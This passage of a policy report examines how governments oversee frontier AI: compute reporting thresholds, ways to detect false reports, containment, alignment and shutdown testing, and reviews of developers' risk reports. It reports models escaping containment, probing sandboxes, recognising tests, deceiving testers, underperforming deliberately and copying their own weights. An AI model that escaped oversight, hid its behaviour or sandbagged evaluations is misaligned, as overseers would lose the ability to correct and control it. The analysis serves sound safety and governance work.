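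| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | No notice before training | In force |

California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as the Korean law and also doesn't require advance notice, so as of December 2026 no general rule in the United States requires developers to tell a government about a training run beforehand. American companies that sell their models in Europe must still notify the Commission.

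### How a government could catch a false report

A company might leave a training run out of its reports, or declare 8 × 10^25 operations when it used twice as many. Governments could check its account against chip sales, electricity use, cloud companies' records and what its staff know.

Only a few firms make advanced AI chips, so their sales records show who could carry out a large run. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, asked Commerce to create a register of every large collection of such chips in the United States, with increasingly direct checks over time. A register would help to find a company that nobody had thought of as a frontier developer, but it would be much less useful for overseeing companies that everybody already watches. The largest developers own far more chips than they would need for a secret run, so their purchases don't show whether they carried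 one out. Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the 29-day run described earlier needs only 5% of that number. Sales records also don't track chips after buyers resell or smuggle them.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which the grid operator will notice. Researchers can also estimate the size of data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. But a site's power supply shows only how much computing it could be doing. A company could be using the chips to train a new model or to answer customers'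 questions, and it can switch them from one to the other overnight.

Cloud companies can check who rents their chips, much as banks check who opens an account. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, recommended such checks for anyone using large amounts of compute. Executive Order 14110 planned a narrower rule, requiring reports only when a foreign customer trained a large model. A cloud company can calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. If someone rents 20,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 60 days, they can perform at most 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. At a realistic 40% of full speed, the total would be only about 4 × 10^25. The rental record therefore gives the company reason to question the customer but doesn't prove that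 the customer broke a rule. A customer could also divide the work among several cloud companies, and the largest developers can avoid these checks by using their own data centres.

Employees can know what a company's chips were used for, and the Future of Life Institute proposed a confidential channel through which they could report risks without going through their employer. Someone who had seen the logs could expose a false declaration, which electricity data can't do. But few employees see the total compute for a model, those who do may own shares worth millions, and a government can't count on one of them coming forward when needed. The channel would work best by deterring executives from lying.

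Belfield describes a more technical check, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. If a company says its chips are idle but is secretly using 10% of them, an auditor who tests 50 chips has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of missing all the busy ones. But an AI company's chips are rarely idle, and the test doesn't show what a busy chip is computing. If the company says its chips are all serving customers, someone must inspect the logs to find out which ones are actually training a model.

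All these checks are better at exposing a secret programme at an unknown company than a false figure reported by a well-known one. To catch false figures, a government would need inspectors with access to the well-known companies' internal records, which is a much bigger step than collecting a quarterly email.

### Whether compute still identifies dangerous models

Even perfectly honest reports are useful only if the models above the threshold are the ones worth knowing about. In 2023, Fist and colleagues argued for basing the threshold on compute because nobody could reliably predict whether a planned model would have a given dangerous ability, and because compute was a decent guide to general ability that developers could calculate in advance. Both points still hold, and Epoch AI continues to find that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests.

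The number of models above a fixed threshold is rising quickly, however. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast what comes next:

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | By | Number of models |
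|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |

Both forecasts are probably too low. They draw on a database of publicly known notable models, so they omit any that a company has not disclosed, which are the ones a government most needs reports on. Listing a few dozen models from a dozen companies is still easy, but testing them all thoroughly would be much harder, and approving them one by one harder still.

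Spending figures from 2026 also show that a run of 10^26 operations has become ordinary for the leading companies. The run in the earlier example takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about 70 times the cost of that run. Officials would therefore learn almost nothing from a report that Anthropic planned to pass 10^26, but they would learn a good deal from the same report by a company they had never heard of.

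The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the legal definition of frontier AI should change as the technology does, because too broad a definition burdens relatively harmless models. A law could, for instance, cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Under Epoch AI's central forecast, only 11 notable models would meet that test in 2030. Such a rule would work well for early warning of abilities that no earlier model had, but badly against misuse. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as helpful in 2030, when its training compute may be a tiny fraction of the largest run's.

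Meanwhile, it takes less and less compute to produce dangerous abilities. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today will require 10^25 in a little over two years. Recent comparisons fit this pattern but don't prove that the rate still holds. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the cyber abilities that the leading closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier and misses more and more models with abilities that once caused alarm.

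Developers can also move abilities from a large model into a small one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If an example averaged 5,000 tokens, training that model on all of them once would have taken less than 10^21 operations, under a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The EU counts the computing used to generate training data, but it is much less clear that a small model's total should include the computing used to train the large one. A government that knew only about large runs would know about the large model and could ask its developer who was collecting the answers, but it would have no record of the small models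 trained on them.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, makes total compute harder to calculate. For a model with N parameters, producing a token takes about 2N operations and learning from one takes about 6N. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and learns from only one, the developer uses 26N operations for each token it learns from, more than four times what the usual formula gives. A company that reported only the formula's result would leave out most of the compute. Attempts can also run on many separate groups of chips, without the fast connections that Executive Order 14110 used to define a cluster. And the process can continue for months with no clear boundary between runs. This is less of a problem for a rule that counts all the compute a model has ever received, as the EU's does, than for a rule about single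 runs.

None of these totals include the compute used when people run a model. A reasoning model can work on a problem for a few seconds or for days, and it generally does better with more time, although its training compute stays the same. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it estimated that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. A developer that runs ten thousand copies of a model in parallel has a far more powerful tool than one that runs ten, but both would file the same training report.

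This evidence supports using compute to decide who must send a short notice and answer questions, where a mistake means a few weeks of unnecessary paperwork. The evidence is much weaker for using compute alone to decide which models need a licence, because a single misplaced threshold could then hold back a harmless model or exempt a dangerous one. It also suggests that Executive Order 14110's lesser-known requirement to report computing clusters may have been more durable than its requirement to report training runs. A large cluster gives its owner the same computing power whether it trains one enormous model, distils many small ones or runs a million agents. A law could go further and apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI computing, with compute as one of the things the company must report.

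### Reporting how AI builds AI

On 26 October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that posted the September letter to the Senate, published a proposal that would require developers to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Training reports leave out this information. At the time, the administration's AI task force was working out how the government should deal with developers.

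Officials would want this information because a company whose models design experiments and write training code could improve them much faster than officials would expect from its compute. It might do so through hundreds of small runs, none large enough to report. A government considering a limit on recursive self-improvement, as California's is, would also need to know how much of this work people still do.

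In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the amount of work OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If that continued, it would grow about eightfold between quarterly reports, so a yearly report would be close to useless as a warning.

Deciding what a company should report is harder. Auditors can check spending on agents against usage records, but spending measures activity rather than influence. An agent that fails at a task a hundred times costs more than one that succeeds at the first attempt, and a company could halve its bill by moving to a cheaper model without giving its staff any more control. Officials would learn more from descriptions of particular decisions, such as who chose the next model's training method and whether anyone could have overruled the agents. These descriptions are difficult to compare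 between companies, and developers would regard them as some of their most valuable secrets, so developers would probably have to submit them only to the government.

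## Can an assessment show that a model is contained, aligned and possible to shut down?

A government can learn from a training-run report that a company is building a powerful model, but not whether the model will stay on the systems it has permission to use, do what its developer intends, or stop when ordered to. Developers can test containment and shutdown much as engineers test other equipment, although the results soon go out of date. Tests of alignment are far less conclusive, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

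### From a risk to a decision

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts risk management methods from aviation and nuclear power. It starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance combines a probability, a severity and a time period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million of damage.

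In aviation, the regulator sets the risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues think AI regulators should in principle do the same, through a democratic process. Until they do, each developer's risk tolerance is implicit in the safeguards it chooses, so outsiders can't easily argue with it.

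No test can measure the probability of a disaster directly, so the developer translates its risk tolerance into pairs of thresholds. The first threshold in each pair is for a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger, usually the model's score on a set of tasks. The second is for a key control indicator, a measurable sign that the safeguards work, such as how often a monitor catches a forbidden action. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises called Cybench needs a specified level of protection against theft. The developer's risk tolerance and the model's score therefore determine how strong the safeguards must be.

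To treat the risk, the developer installs the safeguards and checks that they reach the required strength. A very capable model also needs what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that the model won't cause harm even though it could. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a process with a high level of assurance for a large language model. If the safeguards fall short, the developer must pause development until they are good enough.

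Someone has to be responsible at each point. A senior manager owns each risk and decides how to deal with it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges that manager, a board committee oversees senior management, and internal auditors report to the board. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows part of this pattern. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. This separates advice from decisions, but the leaders who can reject the advice are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

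### A worked example

Suppose a company is training a coding model and plans to let it write software in-house. The company worries that the model might copy its own weights to a computer outside the company's control. With figures made up for illustration, the process could go like this:

1. The company identifies the risk. Published research already describes it, but testers with a free hand also discover a route that nobody had listed: the model sometimes finds passwords in old log files.
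2. It breaks the event into steps. The model has to attempt the copy, get out of its sandbox, and finish before the monitoring system stops it.
3. It sets a tolerance of a 0.1% chance per year that a copy gets out.
4. It measures what it can and estimates the rest. The model will do a million tasks a year, and the company thinks it will attempt a copy in one task in ten million, which makes 0.1 attempts a year. When testers order the model to break out of the sandbox, it succeeds 20% of the time. The monitor may therefore miss no more than 5% of escapes, because 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.
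5. It treats the risk. The monitor misses 10% of staged escapes, so engineers block large outgoing transfers, and the share that gets through falls to 4%.
6. It assigns responsibility. The head of computing infrastructure owns the risk, the chief risk officer challenges the estimates, and the board committee hears from both.

Training continues, and a month later the model succeeds in 60% of the escape tests. The monitor must now miss no more than 1.7%. If the engineers can't achieve that, the company has to repair the sandbox, give the model a third as many tasks, or stop.

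The 20% and the 4% come from tests, but the one in ten million is close to a guess. To support it at the usual 95% confidence by testing alone, the company would need to run about 30 million realistic tests without a single attempt. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the yearly risk is about 10%, a hundred times the tolerance, and nothing else in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Multiplying the figures also assumes the steps are independent. A model that understood its situation might wait until the monitor was down for maintenance, in which case the 4% would not apply.

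Campos and colleagues accept that nobody can yet firmly link test scores to probabilities of harm. The calculation is still useful because it shows board members which number they are relying on without firm evidence.

They want companies to do most of this work before the main training run, partly because a model could escape while its developer is still training it. Good containment also takes a long time to build, and a company is less tempted to cut corners when it doesn't yet have a release date to meet. Once training starts, the developer can concentrate on measuring the model and looking for risks it missed.

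### Testing containment

Assessors test containment by checking whether the model can reach anything it doesn't have permission to use. They can start by listing every file, account, tool and network connection available to the model. They then need to check whether the running system is isolated, because a network diagram may show a barrier that an engineer has since removed. In escape tests, people or other models try as hard as they can to break out of the system.

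OpenAI used its own strongest models as attackers to test its defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that the company had meant to isolate. OpenAI could then strengthen its defences.

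If a model escapes during a containment test, the escape proves that the containment has a flaw and often shows where it is. Passing the test proves much less, because even if 200 attempts all fail, the chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt. A company that runs thousands of agents overnight gives them far more than 200 chances, and the next model may be better at escaping.

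A passing result also applies only to the environment the assessors examined. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems from test environments that were meant to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents.

Containment becomes less important as a model comes into use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The fullest summary is an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. During internal deployment, it relies more on alignment because the model can reach the internet, the company's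 Slack messages and its source code. An assessor could confirm that such a model has only the access the company gave it, but this isn't very reassuring when that access is so broad.

### Testing alignment

To assess alignment, testers examine what the model tries to do, and especially whether it would deceive its developer or undermine the developer's work given the chance. Most of the evidence comes from the model's behaviour. Testers give it thousands of tasks in which it could cheat, hide a mistake or get round a restriction, and count how often it does so. OpenAI also replays records of its own coding sessions to see how a new model would behave in them.

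Incidents outside the tests also provide evidence. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots them on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted, and how deceptive it was. Both matter because a developer can more easily correct an agent that breaks a rule openly than one that also hides what it did.

The main difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will then misbehave in only one test in 10,000. A developer that runs 5,000 tests has about a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be under 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would help a little, but making the tests more realistic would help much more.

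Researchers also look for evidence inside the model by studying the numbers it computes as it works. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when its researchers suppressed the internal signs that the model had recognised a test. This is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, and it suggests that assessors could correct for this by suppressing those signs. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internals. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers might measure the share of a model's components that researchers can explain. Even if that share were 90%, a tendency to deceive might depend on the other 10%.

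Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI assesses how easy each model is to monitor, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Passing an alignment assessment means testers found no serious misalignment in the situations they tried. The model might still misbehave in a situation nobody thought of, or once it has enough power to get away with it. Failing is much more informative, because one clear case of a model sabotaging its developer's work is enough to show that something went wrong in training.

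### Testing shutdown

To assess shutdown, an assessor tests how quickly a developer can stop training and every copy of the model under its control, and whether it can still do so when other systems have failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to have this ability before they began training. Shutdown is much easier to measure than alignment, because an assessor can order a shutdown and time it.

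On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got past its containment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

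OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new run with improvements to alignment rather than resume training the model involved. This was its second slowdown in two months. In August it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an earlier break-in by its models and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities.

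OpenAI's November account describes a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research also stop producing output. The delay occurs because the infrastructure briefly stores its permission to run a model instead of checking it continuously. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

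Thirty-five seconds is much faster than two and a half hours, but it doesn't include the time before someone gives the order. In September the alert alone could have taken 15 minutes. Agents can also do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 17.5 million tokens before they stopped, and it takes only a few tokens to write out a stolen password.

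Drills could test staff as well as equipment. An assessor might stage an unannounced alarm at three in the morning and time how long staff take to decide whether to shut down. The company could repeat the exercise with its central control system switched off. It should also practise restarting, because staff who fear that a halt will ruin a month of training are likely to hesitate. Drills also need to cover models in public use, because the 35-second figure applies only to research.

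A developer cannot shut down stolen or published copies of its model, so the developer of an open model could pass a shutdown test while other people kept running thousands of copies. It is less clear how to treat copies that a cloud company hosts for its own customers. An assessor would need to read the contract and find out whether the cloud company would obey a shutdown order immediately.

### What the European Code requires

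The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns much of the risk management process into commitments. Developers don't have to sign it, but they must meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk one way or another. Most of the large American developers signed in 2025. Meta refused. A developer that has signed goes through these steps:

1. It adopts a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission that a model meets the compute threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives an unredacted copy.
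2. It identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it must look for others.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with levels it defined beforehand, and leaves a safety margin. If they aren't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model, or keep it off the market.
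5. It applies safeguards to the model and protects the weights against theft.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market.
7. It makes particular people responsible for managing the risks, keeps monitoring them after release, and reports serious incidents.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes, so a developer has to examine what its model tends to do as well as what it can do. Testers must use methods that make the model less likely to deceive them, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests. The security commitments treat the model as a possible insider threat that might copy its own weights out of the company.

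The Code covers all three assessments but sets no pass mark for any of them. It sets no maximum time for halting a model and no minimum number of escape tests, and the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, as under SB 53. Unlike California's system, the Code has developers give their full reasoning to an official body, the AI Office, which can ask for more information. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules.

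The developer has to explain in the Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report also describes the tests, with examples of the model's outputs, and includes reports by any outside evaluators. The full report can be up to 15 working days late if the developer has acted in good faith and promptly sends an interim version.

OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the Code and California's law. Under it, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The company must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do.

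A developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to reply to its Model Report. The duty to report applies only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company that uses a model only for its own research probably doesn't have to send a report.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Belfield suggests requiring one before a large training run. Whoever runs the system has to make the argument, and a critic can challenge any step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds of argument for AI. An inability argument is that the model lacks the abilities to cause the harm, a control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument is that it is unlikely to try.

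If the coding model in the earlier example had failed every escape test, the company could have relied on the inability argument. Because it escaped 20% of the time, the company had to rely on the control argument instead. If the monitor can't keep up with a later model, only the alignment argument will be left, which is the hardest to support with tests. The whole industry will be left with only that argument as models improve, unless containment and monitoring improve as quickly.

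OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic has come closer to publishing one. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a much longer argument. Among its main claims are:

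- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly;
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm;
- severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely;
- if such misalignment exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is much weaker than the others. Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on its models not being severely misaligned, or being largely unable to act on it if they are. To show that severe misalignment is unlikely, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly.

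Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. A developer that publishes a worse rating than last time is not using the assessment purely as advertising.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's judgement of this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think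 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. Much of Anthropic's case rested on a small staff survey, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the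 models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In each case METR accepted that the risk was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. Such disagreements are tolerable while models are too weak to do great damage undetected. They would be alarming with more capable models, because the limits on models' abilities that most reassured the reviewers in October would be gone.

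### How good are developers' own frameworks?

Before a developer can assess a model soundly, it must decide what to measure and how it will respond to the result. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to 12 developers' safety frameworks suggest that most haven't done this. Their criteria follow the process that Campos and colleagues recommend. In a version of the study whose figures differ slightly from those given earlier, the median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest and Cohere lowest.

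| Part of the process | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The large gap in governance is hard to excuse, because a company can appoint a chief risk officer without a scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Risk analysis is different, because even combining the best practices from all 12 companies would score only 39%.

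Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. None reached 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Their plans for handling loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, so an outsider can neither predict whether they would pause nor show afterwards that they should have.

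Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Several of the researchers also helped write the framework they used as the standard, so another team might weight the criteria differently. But an assessor can't check a company against a threshold that the company never defined, however good its private practices are.

### What experts expect from assessments

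Nobody has measured how much compulsory assessments reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) instead surveyed 76 experts, in fields ranging from AI safety to weapons and critical infrastructure, about 27 measures. The experts judged whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias.

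Depending on the risk, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective, and 62% to 87% said the same of outside audits before release. Between 63% and 83% favoured having outsiders check how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. Sharing information about incidents and security threats had the most support, at 70% to 91%. The researchers picked out eight measures that scored well against all four risks, which did not include registering training runs in advance.

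The survey is weaker evidence for the three assessments than these percentages suggest. Loss of control wasn't one of the four risks. The researchers also assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. An expert could therefore support the assessments in the survey and still doubt that anyone can assess alignment well today. Only about 8% of those surveyed worked in industry, so few had first-hand experience of such assessments inside a company.

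### Useful discipline or false assurance

People who want to require assessments can point to the faults that developers and reviewers have already found. OpenAI's models found holes in the company's containment before another model could use them without permission. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning only because Anthropic had written it down. Risk reports can also reveal embarrassing facts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among the August disclosures a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. An assessment can be worthwhile without proving that a model is safe, for example if it lets engineers find a broken shutdown system during a drill instead of an emergency.

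Critics worry about how companies and governments will use a passing assessment. A company that has already spent a billion dollars on a model has a strong incentive to look for an argument that the risk is low, and a busy official may remember only the word "low". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, even with its staff placed inside the company, because it has too few people, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR's willingness to publish severe criticism counts against the charge that it is too close, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, since Anthropic didn't need METR's agreement to keep using its own models.

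The two sides disagree partly because they assume different things would happen without an assessment. If companies would train and use the same models anyway, even a crude assessment helps, because it finds some faults and costs little compared with the training run. If a government would otherwise have stopped a dangerous run but allows it because the model passed, the assessment does harm. The danger of false assurance is therefore greatest where an alignment test helps decide whether a company may loosen containment or give a model more access. A law could reduce that danger by making failures binding and giving passes less weight. A company that failed an escape test or a shutdown drill would have to stop and fix the fault, but one that passed an alignment test would still have to keep its containment, its monitoring and its ability to shut the model down.

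## Does disclosure change what developers do?

Outsiders learn about most safety assessments from documents that the developers write. Supporters of mandatory disclosure expect a law like SB 53 to make developers publish more of these documents, make them accurate enough for people to act on, and eventually behave more safely. One of these effects doesn't guarantee the next. Developers could publish more documents that nobody reads, and many people could read accurate documents without any model becoming safer as a result.

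Each possible effect of a disclosure law needs different evidence. To show that a law increased publication, researchers would compare documents from before and after it took effect. They would also have to look at topics the law doesn't cover, because companies might have published more anyway. To check the documents' accuracy, someone has to repeat the company's tests or see its internal records. To show that people use the documents, researchers would have to find customers, investors or officials who made a different decision because of one. To show that companies act more safely, they would need to measure conduct, such as how often models escape, how long a shutdown takes and how many releases companies delay.

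Even with good records of what developers do, it would be hard to show that the law caused any change. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so researchers could in principle compare companies above and below that threshold, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If five of them had four serious escapes between them in the year before the law and two in the year after, chance could easily explain the difference. Requiring developers to report incidents also reveals more of them, so the reported number may rise while the actual number falls.

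### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere score developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses well enough. The information covers what went into the model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the scores, describes the aim as getting developers to share more and tracking whether they do.

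| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Main source of information | Researchers' search of public documents | Reports from the companies | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

The average transparency score rose by 21 points in 2024, largely because the researchers began asking companies for reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) treats the results as a sign that the Index, along with other pressures, makes companies more open. That seems right about what companies publish, since they disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each that they had never made public.

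The average score then fell by 17 points in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), but this edition is not directly comparable with the previous one. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four did badly. Without these four companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their inclusion accounts for about half of the fall.

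Some companies became less open, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs published the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

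Developers disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, who uses their models and what effects that use has. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size. Most companies published tests of capabilities and risks, but usually with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Publishing more documents had therefore not made the companies much easier for outsiders to check.

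Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, public pressure can push the worst performers to improve without giving the leaders much reason to do the same, and a law might be needed to make companies release the information they least want to share.

The Index can't yet show whether SB 53 works. The latest edition came out just before the act took effect, so it serves as a baseline. Most of its indicators also concern matters that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as training data and energy use, so a company could comply fully with the act and still score badly. A high score also doesn't mean that a company is safe, because a developer could earn the same point for publishing the results of a risk assessment whether they were disastrous or excellent.

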